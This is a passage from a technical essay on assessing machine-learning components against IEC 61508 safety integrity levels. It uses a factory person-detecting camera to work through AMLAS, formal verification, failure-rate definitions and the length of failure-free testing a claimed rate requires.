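| Traceability to safety requirements | Applies as usual | Sometimes difficult, because the requirement is hard to define |
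| Coding standards and restricted languages | Apply | Very difficult to apply |
| Full coverage of statements and branches | Applies | Applies to the code describing the model, but is less informative |
| Limits on module size | Apply | Limits on nodes, connections or layers take their place |
| Black-box testing | Applies | Applies |
| Impact analysis before a change | Applies | Applies, with foreseeable triggers for change planned in advance |

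Surprisingly, the annex calls stateless design, in which a program keeps no memory between inputs, inappropriate for AI, although a network that classifies one image at a time works this way. Its comments on tools are more helpful. General-purpose training frameworks such as TensorFlow are difficult to certify, but the annex describes TensorRT, which converts a finished model into a program for inference, as certified.

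Developers should be careful with the many rows marked "applicable", because the annex covers only class I elements, those that existing safety standards can handle, though its comments often concern models that probably belong in class II. A developer can use the annex to defend the library. For the trained model, the report offers a different method, the three-stage realization principle.

The first stage is data acquisition. The second is knowledge induction, which includes training and draws on human knowledge as well as data. In the third, processing, the model turns new inputs into outputs. For each stage, the team chooses desirable properties, identifies the topics that affect them and selects methods to address those topics. It then sets acceptance criteria and combines these criteria in an argument that the remaining risk is tolerable.

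The car-camera example lists seven properties, including specifiability, robustness and domain shift (whether the network still operates within the range of its training data). Domain shift concerns the second and third stages. For the factory camera, the team might record the range of brightness in the training images and have the computer raise an alarm when a new image falls outside that range. The example treats the pedestrian network as class II on the grounds that methods exist for every property. But it lists data-set coverage as a measure without setting a required level, so two teams could follow the same steps and accept very different models.

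*Locks for the use of IEC 61508 to ML Safety-Critical Applications*, a paper from INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, is more critical in its assessment for process plants and machinery. ("Locks" here means obstacles.) It finds the standard unsuitable for algorithms as complex as machine learning can be, because of the standard's general concepts. To overcome the obstacles, it suggests a new safety life cycle, a minimum level of transparency and explainability, and a demonstration of robustness that combines formal verification, testing and new metrics. Two of these overlap with TR 5469. The transparency requirement is stricter, and a large image network might fail it however well it performed.

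### AMLAS: an argument instead of a checklist

If the prescribed techniques no longer provide convincing evidence of safety, the developer can argue for safety directly in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), developed at the University of York, describes how to make the part of this argument that concerns the learned component.

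The work has six stages. The team first decides which system safety requirements the component must satisfy, then translates them into requirements that developers can test on a model. The next four stages cover data, training, verification and integration of the model into the real system. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if one fails.

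The translation in the second stage requires much of the engineering judgement. In one of the York examples, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct positions. This is translated into a limit for the model, which may not draw a rectangle around a pedestrian that is more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest one that would contain the whole person. A tester can check that limit on any labelled image, but somebody must also show that a car whose model meets it will brake in time.

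AMLAS considers four properties of data: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. For the factory, relevant data would come from the same camera model as the installed system, and accurate data would be correctly labelled. Balanced data would include enough images of crouching workers as well as standing ones, and complete data would cover the range of conditions, including the night shift.

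The method's main advantage over a checklist is that an assessor can see which claim each test supports and challenge the claims with weak support. However, it takes the risk target from the wider safety process, and its argument assumes that the requirements given to the component are correct. It was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use. It also has no table for converting a finished argument into a SIL, so an assessor can use it to organise the evidence for SIL 2 but not to decide whether that evidence is sufficient.

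*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward. Because such a program has no fixed set of labelled examples, the paper replaces the data sets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan, which an independent group writes. If the program learns in a simulator, the four data properties apply to the simulator, which must, for instance, reproduce real motion accurately. Judging single actions is also less useful, because an action that looks harmless may lead to a collision ten steps later.

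Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. The collision requirement is ambiguously worded, but its figure of 0.1 presumably means that the vehicle may hit the obstacle in up to one mission in ten. At one mission an hour, that would be 0.1 collisions per hour, 10,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The example shows how to build the argument, but it is not evidence that reinforcement learning can support a SIL.

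### Grading the rigour of AI development

IEC 61508 requires more rigorous work at higher SILs, and *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet et al., 2023) proposes a similar scale for AI, the "AI-SIL". The developer first separates the function into conventional and AI-based parts, then sets the AI part's level by combining the function's assigned SIL with the complexity of the inputs and the non-determinism of the outputs. Two networks in SIL 2 functions could thus require different amounts of work. This seems sensible, because a model that reads three temperatures can behave unexpectedly in far fewer ways than one that reads camera images. But the scale grades only the effort and, as with TS 22440, industry does not yet know what results that effort brings.

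A research tool from 2024 goes further and outputs an achievable SIL. The user rates how well a development meets 44 requirements, and the tool compares the ratings with ideal profiles for SIL 1 to SIL 3 and for an unsuitable method. In its developers' trials, a deep-learning model without explanations was rated unsuitable. A model with rudimentary explanations was closest to SIL 1 on one measure and to the unsuitable profile on another. A simple explainable network reached SIL 2 even though its ratings included no hazard analysis. That is a serious flaw, because a function has no required SIL until somebody has analysed the hazard. The tool could help a team find missing work, but its output can't justify credit.

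Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models also use levels, such as AI Safety Levels. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes these as a potential analogue of SILs and suggests developing equivalent industry standards, while acknowledging long-standing reservations about SILs. The resemblance is limited because those levels depend on what a model can do, whereas a SIL depends on the risk reduction required from one function.

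### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property for every input in a defined set. For a neural network, the proof can cover inputs that no tester has tried, so it is the closest substitute for the reasoning that a reviewer applies to readable code.

A toy network with two input pixels illustrates the method. The pixels have brightness 0.6 and 0.2. The network subtracts the second from the first, replaces any negative result with zero, doubles it and subtracts 0.3. A score above zero means "person", and here the score is 0.5. Now let each pixel vary by up to 0.1. The first lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, so their difference lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and the score between 0.1 and 0.9. The output is "person" for all of these infinitely many images. If the pixels may vary by up to 0.2, both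 can have brightness 0.4, which gives a score of −0.3, so the output is no longer "person" for every image in the range.

Engineers call this property local robustness. For an image x, a network f and a permitted change ε, it states that

f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.

In larger networks, the calculated ranges tend to become wider than the true ones with each layer, so a verification program may fail to prove something that is true. The program can then check separately the cases where a unit's result is negative and where it is positive. If n units could have either sign, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases.

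Better methods have greatly raised the practical limit. In 2017, the program Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 hidden units. By 2025, the test problems in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition between verification programs, included image networks with millions of parameters. There is no single maximum size, because the difficulty also depends on the network's structure and on how much the input may vary. Proofs for large image networks usually cover small changes to one image at a time. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes formal proof as "hardly possible" for a whole AI application, which is still a fair assessment for a complete camera system.

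Besides their size, the aircraft networks had the advantage that their five inputs were physical quantities such as distance and speed. Engineers could therefore state what the network should advise when another aircraft was far away and slow. Proving that the network does this verifies a meaningful part of the specification. The factory camera's inputs are pixels, and nobody can state in terms of pixel brightness which images contain a person.

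Local robustness avoids the problem by taking the network's answer for one image as the reference. Suppose the network outputs "no person" for the worker crouching in a coat the colour of the floor. A verification program might correctly prove that the output stays the same for every slightly brighter or darker version of that image, and the machine would keep moving in every case. The proof would not reveal the error, because it contains no information about whether a worker is in the picture.

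## Defining a dangerous failure rate for a learned component

A SIL 2 claim for the stop function depends on how often the camera's neural network will miss a person during operation, and neither development records nor proofs show this. IEC 61508 assigns failure rates only to hardware, and a trained network with fixed parameters contains nothing random. Assigning it a rate therefore first requires an explanation of where the randomness comes from.

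### A fixed network and random inputs

The network always gives the same output for the same image, but the images vary, because workers arrive in different clothes and postures and nobody controls the order. The network handles some of these situations wrongly, and each of them turns up with some frequency. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a paper on aircraft systems, expresses this as

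Pr(failure) = Σ 1(x) × Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x. The term 1(x) equals 1 if the network's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. Training fixes these ones and zeros permanently. Pr(x) is the probability that x occurs, and all the randomness is in this term.

Suppose that people enter the machine's working area in only four ways.

| Way of entering | Share of entries | Network's output |
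|---|---|---|
| Upright, ordinary clothes | 97.9% | Person |
| Crouching, ordinary clothes | 2% | Person |
| Upright, coat the colour of the floor | 0.09% | Person |
| Crouching, coat the colour of the floor | 0.01% | No person |

The failure probability is 0.0001, or one entry in 10,000. If the factory then issues the coat to everybody, people crouch in it on about 2 per cent of entries, and the failure probability rises about 200-fold.

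Pai proves that if every wrong answer counts as one error, this probability equals the generalisation error, the machine learning term for a model's expected error on new inputs. The error rate on a test set therefore estimates a failure probability, provided that the test set contains each kind of image in the same proportion as in use. Blurred images and images taken through dirty lenses should be as common in the test set as they are in the factory.

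Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that test sets rarely meet this condition, because people assemble them by category or convenience rather than by random sampling. They allow exceptions, such as all the X-rays one hospital took in a year, which can serve as a random sample for that hospital as long as its X-rays change little from year to year. Similarly, a factory that recorded every entry at one machine for a year could treat the recordings as a random sample, but only for that machine.

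### Missed frames and missed people

Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, and a worker needs half a second to walk from the edge of the monitored area to the point where the machine can no longer stop in time. The network then has five frames in which to detect the worker, and the controller opens the contactors as soon as the network outputs "person" for one of them. A missed frame is one that shows a person but for which the network outputs "no person", and a missed person is someone for whom all five frames are missed.

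The safety function fails dangerously only when the network detects a person too late for the machine to stop in time, or not at all. If the network misses a worker in two frames and detects them in the third, the machine still stops in time. Detection in the sixth frame is too late and counts as a dangerous failure. Detecting a person in an empty area stops production unnecessarily, but it is a safe failure.

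*Safe AI* (2022) links component faults to system failures with P(Failure | Faulty), the probability that the system is unsafe given that its perception unit has violated its specification. Here it would be the probability that a missed frame leads to a missed person. A designer should not reduce the figure again to account for the many missed people who would escape injury. The risk assessment used to set the required SIL normally includes the chance of escape already, so this would count it twice.

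Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, call a wrong answer an error and reserve "failure" for a component that can no longer perform its function at all. By their definition, a network that overlooks one worker has made an error but has not failed. The machine keeps moving in either case, so the miss has to count in the SIL calculation whichever term is used.

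Multiplying the miss rates for individual frames gives the probability of missing a person only if the misses are independent. If they are, a network that misses 1 per cent of the frames that show a person will miss all five frames with a probability of 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. With ten entries an hour, that gives 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, which is a SIL 4 figure.

But successive frames show the same worker in the same coat against the same floor. Suppose that one entry in 1,000 involves a person the network misses in every frame, and that it misses 0.9 per cent of the frames of everybody else, independently. The overall share of missed frames is still 1 per cent, so frame accuracy alone cannot distinguish this case from the previous one. Yet the probability of missing a person is now about 0.001, ten million times higher than before, and the machine fails to stop for somebody about once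 every 100 hours.

Pai's own example has the same difficulty. An aircraft taxis towards a no-entry sign, and a network has 12 images in which to detect it. The system confirms the sign if at least six images produce a detection, so seven misses are enough to lose it. The safety assessment permits a missed sign in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. If p is the probability of missing the sign in one image and the images are independent, then

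Pr(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1 the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the limit, and p can rise to about 0.124 before the result exceeds it. But if all 12 images always shared the same outcome, a network with p = 0.1 would miss one sign in ten.

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and therefore uses the formula only to set requirements. Developers have to verify the finished system on realistic image sequences, because a network can meet the limit of 0.1 per image and still miss far too many signs. The tests have to count signs or, at the factory, people, because an hour of video from the camera contains 36,000 frames but perhaps only ten entries.

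Published accuracy figures can't be compared directly with the SIL table either. Goldman and Tsotsos compared the SIL limits with the error rate of about 1 per cent that leading models achieved on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. The gap is large, but the ImageNet rate is per image and the SIL limits are per hour or per demand, so working out the size of the gap requires knowing how often people enter and how the errors cluster.

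### Charging the model to the random-failure budget

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose including the model's errors in the SIL calculation. Braband works for the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They regard machine learning as a form of statistics, comparable to fitting a line to data points, so a trained model has an error probability just as a fitted line has a margin of error. Under their proposal, an assessor would assign part of the budget for random dangerous failures to the algorithm and the rest to the hardware.

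Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using a single measured number. In the camera's terms, suppose that software reduces each entry to one score, and that people ("left") tend to have lower scores than empty scenes ("right"). Each group's scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with means m_L and m_R and standard deviations σ_L and σ_R. The system answers "left" if the score is at most z and "right" if it is higher. The two error probabilities are

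α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L) / σ_L), for a "left" object classified as "right"

β = Φ((z − m_R) / σ_R), for a "right" object classified as "left"

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. Here α is the probability of missing a person and β the probability of stopping the machine for nothing.

The system estimates the unknown means and standard deviations from samples, and these estimates may be too favourable. Braband and Schäbe therefore replace them with confidence bounds, chosen so that the true value is worse than the bound with a probability of only γ. Their text and formulas are inconsistent about which bounds to use for the means, so the derivation is worth repeating.

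As long as z is above m_L, α grows when m_L rises, because the people's scores move towards the threshold. It also grows when σ_L rises, because more of the scores spread past it. The unfavourable values are therefore the upper bounds for both:

upper bound for m_L = sample mean + t × s / √n

upper bound for σ_L = s × √((n − 1) / χ²)

Here n is the number of "left" samples and s is their standard deviation. A t-distributed variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds t with probability γ, and a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom falls below χ² with probability γ. For β, the unfavourable values are the lower bound for m_R and the upper bound for σ_R. This matches the paper's text, but the paper's formulas give a lower bound for m_L and an upper bound for m_R, which are the favourable bounds.

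At SIL 1 in low-demand mode, the probability of failure on demand must stay below 0.1. Braband and Schäbe suggest a maximum of 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the algorithm, with

0.05 = α + 2γ

for example α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. The factor of two is there because α depends on two bounds, and either could be wrong. If both hold, the system misses at most a share α of the people. The formula in effect treats the remaining cases, which have a probability of at most 2γ, as certain failures.

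Suppose 100 people give a mean score of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. With γ = 0.0125, t is about 2.28 and χ² about 70.2, so the upper bounds are 10.46 for the mean and 2.38 for the standard deviation. An α of 0.025 requires a threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, which puts z at 15.11. Without the confidence bounds, z would be 13.92.

The mistaken formulas use the lower bound for the mean, 9.54, which would give a threshold of 14.20. If the true values were then as bad as the proper bounds allow, the system would miss 5.7 per cent of people, more than the algorithm's entire budget. However, raising the threshold z from 13.92 to 15.11 increases the share of false alarms from about 0.1 per cent to 0.7 per cent if empty scenes have a mean score of 20 and a standard deviation of 2.

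The sum α + 2γ adds two kinds of probability, since α describes how often people with unusual scores turn up and γ describes how far to trust the estimates. Braband and Schäbe note that it is Bayesian to read γ as the probability that the true value lies outside the bound. Such a reading treats probability as a degree of belief and requires a starting assumption. A wrong bound also differs in its effect from a random hardware fault, because every copy of the system has the higher miss rate for as long as it is in use.

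The example also assumes that the scores are known to follow normal distributions. For a real image network, nobody knows the equivalent distribution. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic and end by challenging other researchers to solve a simple case. The researchers are given some points on a plane that belong to two classes, with no knowledge of what produced them, and must state the assumptions under which a classifier could be justified for a given SIL. Braband and Schäbe argue that if nobody can do this for two dimensions, at least some kinds of AI cannot be used in safety functions.

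### The required success rate per person

The camera works in high-demand mode, so its limit is a rate per hour. Morikawa and Matsubara adapt a criterion for this case from the protective-sensor specification IEC TS 62998-1:

P > 1 − L/D

L is the highest permitted rate of dangerous failures per hour, D is the number of demands per hour, and P is the probability that the output is acceptable when a demand occurs. If D people enter each hour and the system misses each with probability 1 − P, it misses an average of D × (1 − P) people an hour, which must be below L.

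For SIL 2, L is 10⁻⁶ per hour. With ten entries an hour, P must exceed 1 − 10⁻⁷, so the camera must miss fewer than one person in ten million. The limit for the network alone is stricter, because L covers the whole safety function. If the designer follows Braband and Schäbe and reserves half of L for hardware, the network must miss fewer than one person in 20 million.

Doubling the number of entries per hour halves the permitted probability of a miss, so a network that qualifies at one machine may not qualify at a busier one. IEC TS 62998-1 also sets fixed minimum values for different performance classes. Morikawa and Matsubara give 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for the class that corresponds to SIL 3, which is what the formula yields for four demands an hour. At ten demands an hour, the formula requires 1 − 10⁻⁸, so a designer who used the class value would accept a network that misses people two and a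 half times as often as the formula allows.

Their example is a model that measures distance, whose output is acceptable if the error stays within a safe range. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and only overestimating the distance to a person is dangerous. An error exceeds 5.2 standard deviations in that direction about once in ten million measurements, so the designer could meet the criterion by stopping the machine 26 cm earlier. But a thousand measurements reveal very little about errors that should occur once in ten million. If the model occasionally takes a reflection for the worker and is wrong by two metres, the normal distribution greatly underestimates how often large errors occur. A network that answers only "person" or "no person" doesn't have a safe range that the designer could widen.

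Morikawa and Matsubara rate this criterion as one of the two least burdensome of the five safety concepts they compare, partly because it needs no extra hardware and they consider the measurement work light. The work may be light if P has to be 99 per cent, but not if it has to be 1 − 10⁻⁷. Braband and Schäbe's method becomes equally demanding at this level, because with α + 2γ below 10⁻⁷, each confidence bound would have to hold with a probability of more than 99.999995 per cent.

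### Bounds from learning theory

Statistical learning theory offers another way to a number. It studies how far a model's error on future inputs can exceed the error that its developers measured. Kaindl and Kramer propose calculating such a generalisation bound for the network and using it in the system's hazard analysis. A typical bound states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + f(H, S, δ)

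where S is the set of training data and H is the set of models that the training procedure could have produced. The allowance f depends on H because training selects a model that does well on the training images, and some of its success may be luck. The more models there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one of them does well by chance.

In one of the simplest bounds, the allowance for N possible models and n training images is

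f = √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million. With 100,000 training images, f is about 10.5. This puts the upper bound on the network's error rate at 1,050 per cent, which is no constraint because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

Better bounds use more informative measures than the number of possible models, such as how much the trained network can be compressed without making it much less accurate. Kaindl and Kramer reported in 2020 that such bounds still differed from the measured errors by orders of magnitude but ranked models in roughly the right order, so developers could use them to choose between models. Even great progress on these bounds may not help with the camera. A guarantee that the error is at most 1 per cent would be impressive for a large network, but 1 per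 cent is 100,000 times a limit of 10⁻⁷.

Testing the finished network on new images avoids the problem with N, because only one model is involved. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples are enough to estimate the sign detector's error to within 0.012, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the estimate is off by more than that. The number of samples required grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so the formula is impractical for estimating an error to within 10⁻⁷. Pai describes the formula as pessimistic.

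All these bounds assume that the data come from the same source as the images in use. Kaindl and Kramer's procedure can violate this assumption, because developers respond to a bound that is too high by adding training data, particularly unusual cases, and training again. A training set in which half of the workers crouch may well produce a better network, but the network's error on that set does not estimate its error in a factory where 2 per cent of them crouch. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge this problem, which a separate test set with the factory's real proportions would avoid.

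### A λ for artificial intelligence

If a network had its own λ, an engineer could add it to the rates of the camera, the controller and the contactors. *A Structured Approach to Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (Putzer and Wozniak, 2020) proposes such a quantity, λ_AI. In its development life cycle, teams follow an "AI blueprint", a template process for one kind of AI, such as a neural network that learns from labelled examples. The process starts from the requirements and ends with a finished component and its λ_AI. Putzer and Wozniak say that λ_AI is conceptually similar to a hardware λ but needs a different calculation, which they leave to later papers. Braband and Schäbe had already noticed that a 2019 talk by Putzer did not define λ_AI.

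The gap is a serious one, because Putzer and Wozniak also call λ_AI a "confidence level". A hardware λ is a number of failures per hour, whereas confidence concerns how sure somebody is of a claim. If λ_AI is to be a rate, the obvious definition in the symbols used above is

λ_AI = D × (1 − P)

Under this definition, following a development process is not enough to establish λ_AI, because the process doesn't determine P and the supplier of the network doesn't know how many people will walk up to the customer's machine. The supplier could at most state P for a described set of operating conditions, and the designer of the machine would multiply it by the local demand rate. Kaindl and Kramer similarly suggest that a network's operating conditions could be handled like temperature for hardware, which has different failure probabilities at different temperatures.

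The life cycle became part of VDE-AR-E 2842-61, a series of German application guides from VDE, an electrical engineering association. Putzer co-chaired the working group. *AI-Blueprint for Deep Neural Networks* (Wozniak, Putzer and Cârlan, 2021) explains the approach, which treats AI as a third kind of technology beside hardware and software and gives it its own process, with methods and metrics for each phase.

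In an interview for medizin&technik's *Neuer Standard* (2021), Putzer adds "uncertainty-related faults" to the familiar random and systematic ones. He attributes them to the way a neural network compresses data, selects features and combines them into a result, which he says nobody can yet describe clearly in mathematical terms. The guide offers methods for each phase of development, and developers choose among them and justify their choice. VDE's *Development and trustworthiness of autonomous/cognitive systems* (2025), the catalogue entry for the part on hardware, software and AI components, also mentions blueprints and qualification but no failure rate. λ_AI seems to have led to a category of faults and a way of working, but not to a failure rate that an engineer could add to the others.

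Slides by Fraunhofer IESE (2022), a German software research institute, also discuss the VDE series and give a more concrete number. The institute's "uncertainty wrapper" is software around a model that estimates the probability that each output is wrong. The estimate accounts for the model's own limits, the quality of the input (rain, for example) and the chance that the model is operating outside its intended context. In one illustration the uncertainty is 32 per cent. This estimate applies to a single output, so it isn't a failure rate. If the estimates were accurate, their average over many outputs would be the expected share of wrong outputs, but a developer would still have to work out how often wrong frames lead to a missed person.

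### Whether a systematic failure can have a rate

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that software failures are systematic, so measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help uncover the design problems behind the failures. IEC 61508 also treats software failures as systematic, including the failure to detect the worker in the floor-coloured coat.

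The reply comes from software reliability theory, which studies how often programs fail in use. Its central concept is the operational profile, which describes how often a program receives each kind of input. A faulty program always fails on the input that triggers the fault, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive. A failure can therefore be systematic and still have a rate, because "systematic" describes its cause and the rate describes how often it happens. Pai's formula applies this idea.

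Safety engineers already accept rates for some failures not caused by wear. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry definition, contrasts random failures with systematic ones but allows random failures to depend on demands as well as on time. Its examples include human errors caused by stress, tiredness or lack of attention. Analysts give such errors a probability even though they have causes.

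Kaindl and Kramer point out that IEC 61508 itself has an informative annex, in Part 7, on estimating failure probabilities for existing software from its operating history. Developers might use it to show that a program built to SIL 1 requirements is good enough for SIL 2. The annex sets strict conditions, including that the history come from exactly the same software, but it still assumes that systematic failures can have a rate.

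The claim that measurement is infeasible is therefore too broad. If a network misses one person in 10,000, a reasonably large test will show it. Measuring a miss rate of one in ten million may well be impracticable because of the amount of evidence required, but the same would be true of a very reliable valve.

The other half of the objection is harder to answer. Developers cannot tell from a rate of 10⁻⁴ that the network is missing crouching workers in a certain coat, and a team that concentrates on the total may never find out. An average can also hide where the danger is. Suppose that 100,000 machines use the same network, and that it misses nobody at any of them except one, where a worker it never detects enters once every ten hours. The average over all the machines is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, right at the SIL 2 limit, but the rate at that one machine is 0.1 per hour, 100,000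 times higher. Failure rates for valves of the same type also differ from plant to plant, but rarely by so much. A developer therefore needs separate figures for different sites, clothes and postures, and an assessor should not accept one good average as sufficient evidence.

A measured failure rate also becomes out of date when someone discovers a cause of failure. Once the developers know about the coat, the next miss it causes comes from a known defect, which they should correct even if the total is within the budget. A measured rate can therefore supplement the development evidence but not replace it. Pai expects aviation rules to require both for learned components. Kaindl and Kramer suggest that the safety case for a learned component could one day be better than the usual case for conventional software, because it would include a failure probability. The camera would first need a demonstrated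 miss rate below one in ten million.

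## How much evidence a failure rate needs

A component that has never failed in a test may still fail too often in use. If the camera network detects 10,000 people in a row, its miss rate could easily be one in 20,000, which is 500 times the SIL 2 limit of one in ten million at ten entries an hour. A short calculation gives the required length of a failure-free run, but it relies on conditions that are hard to meet with images.

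### The zero-failure test

If a component fails on each demand with probability p, independently of the other demands, it completes n demands without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor wants this probability to be small for any component that is worse than the limit, so that such a component would be unlikely to pass. At a confidence level C, with p set to the limit, the run must satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives

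n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. For a PFD limit of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, this is 2.996 / 0.01005, or 299 demands. If failures instead occur at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of T hours without one is e^(−λT), and the same reasoning gives

T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

which is about 3/λ at 95 per cent confidence.

| SIL | Failure-free demands for the upper PFD limit | Failure-free hours for the upper PFH limit | Failure-free hours in Annex D of IEC 61508-7 |
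|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| 2 | 299 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 2,995 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 29,956 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ |

For the camera at SIL 2, three million hours would take 342 years on one machine, or about four months on a thousand. About 30 million people would enter in that time, and the network would have to detect every one of them early enough.

The test also rejects many good components. A network whose miss rate is a tenth of the limit has a 26 per cent chance of missing at least one person during the run. An assessor can allow for misses, but the run must then be longer, at about 4.7/λ for one miss and 6.3/λ for two. For the camera, allowing one miss would add 1.7 million hours to the run.

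### Proven in use

Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which covers operating history, applies this mathematics to software that existed before the project began. The first edition (IEC, 2000) allows developers to add up the hours from several sites if the sites run the identical software version in similar conditions and have an effective system for reporting failures.

The annex requires ten times as many hours as the formula gives for the upper limits. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains that the annex starts from the lower end of each SIL band, which is 10⁻⁷ per hour for SIL 2. This may simply be caution, or it may be because a component is only part of a safety function and should account for only about a tenth of the function's allowed failure rate. That would make sense for the camera, because the contactors can fail too. ISO 26262 requires only 70 per cent confidence, which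 reduces 3/λ to 1.2/λ.

Published figures for the same SIL can therefore differ by a factor of ten, and people sometimes mix them. Braband and Schäbe quote 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1, as in the annex, but 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4, where the annex gives 3 × 10⁹. The hours required for the two levels should differ by a factor of 1,000, so one of their figures is presumably a mistake. This doesn't affect their conclusion that so many failure-free hours are hard to accumulate and that assessors will have to analyse the model itself.

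The annex recommends its method particularly for operating systems, but Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, considers this close to infeasible. An operating system retains information while it runs, so only a whole session, from start-up to shutdown, could count as an independent trial. Sessions hardly ever repeat, and nobody can show that future sessions will resemble the recorded ones. The mathematics is much better suited to a protection function that returns to the same initial state after every demand.

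The camera network is an easier case than an operating system in this respect because it classifies each image without retaining anything from earlier ones. A tester can therefore treat one person's entry, with its handful of frames, as one trial. A network that tracks people from frame to frame would have to reset between entries for each entry to count as a separate trial.

The third edition of IEC 61508-7 revises the annex. The changes include new wording, explanations and examples for "proven in use", according to the edition's entry in the Genorma standards catalogue.

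### Few tests for rare demands

A claim at the upper limit of SIL 2 needs 299 demands in low-demand mode or three million hours in high-demand mode. These amounts are similar if demands occur once a year, since 299 years is 2.6 million hours. Low-demand testing can take less time because testers can stage the demands one after another instead of waiting for them.

For example, a network might watch a compressor through a camera and shut off the gas when it detects a fire. If fires occur once in five years and the function needs a PFD below 0.01, the testers need 299 fires without a miss, or 598 if the network may account for only half of the allowed PFD. A team could film that many in a few weeks. For SIL 1 the formula gives only 29, although Annex D sets a minimum of more than 100 test cases for its simple test.

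These few tests are hard to design, however. The 299 fires have to be a fair sample of the fires that might break out at this compressor, and the plant may have had only two in its history. The testers must decide how many should be small, smoky or half hidden behind a pipe, and the result depends on those decisions. The camera at the machine needs 30 million entries, but a fair sample is easier to get because the correct mix of people walks past it every day.

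The factory can therefore collect evidence before anyone relies on the network. It can leave the laser scanner in charge of stopping the machine and record what the network would have done. Each person the network misses then counts as a failure without being put at risk.

### What makes a demand count

Suppose ten volunteers each walk up to the machine 30 times, and the network detects them every time. If the 300 trials were independent, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate would be just below 1 per cent. But if the outcome depends entirely on the person's build and clothing, the testers have observed only ten independent cases. The bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 per cent, which is too high even for SIL 1 in low-demand mode. Repeating the same walks would not lower the bound, so the testers would need to test more people, in more kinds of clothing, on more days.

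The demands must also occur in the same proportions as they will in use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the two distributions be identical, not merely similar. Their example is software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never appears in the supplier's operating records. If it occasionally occurs at the customer's site, the program will occasionally fail there, even though the inputs otherwise match.

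Taken literally, this requirement would rule out almost every use of field data, including most data on valves. A more workable version would allow differences that are too small to matter at the rate in question. For a limit of 10⁻⁷, very small differences matter. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured the assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon malfunctioned. The developer had not known about the dependency, so comparing known operating conditions would not have revealed it.

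Someone also has to notice the failures. When the network misses a person, the machine keeps running, the person usually walks away unharmed, and the network's log doesn't show the miss. If the factory records only half of the misses, a run with no recorded misses has to be twice as long to support the same claim. The laser scanner can provide a reference, but if both devices miss the same person, there is no record. Labelling errors can also create apparent misses, and with 30 million entries, an error rate of one in a million could produce 30 of them. Someone has to investigate each one, and it is tempting to explain away a real miss.

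Failure records that lack detail can also make a component look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a component that decides whether an automated car should intervene. Some logs show that the component was wrong but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad prove worst-case bounds with and without this detail, and find that even cautious use of the less detailed records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. A factory should therefore record from the start whether each error was a missed person or an unnecessary stop.

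### The limits from 1993

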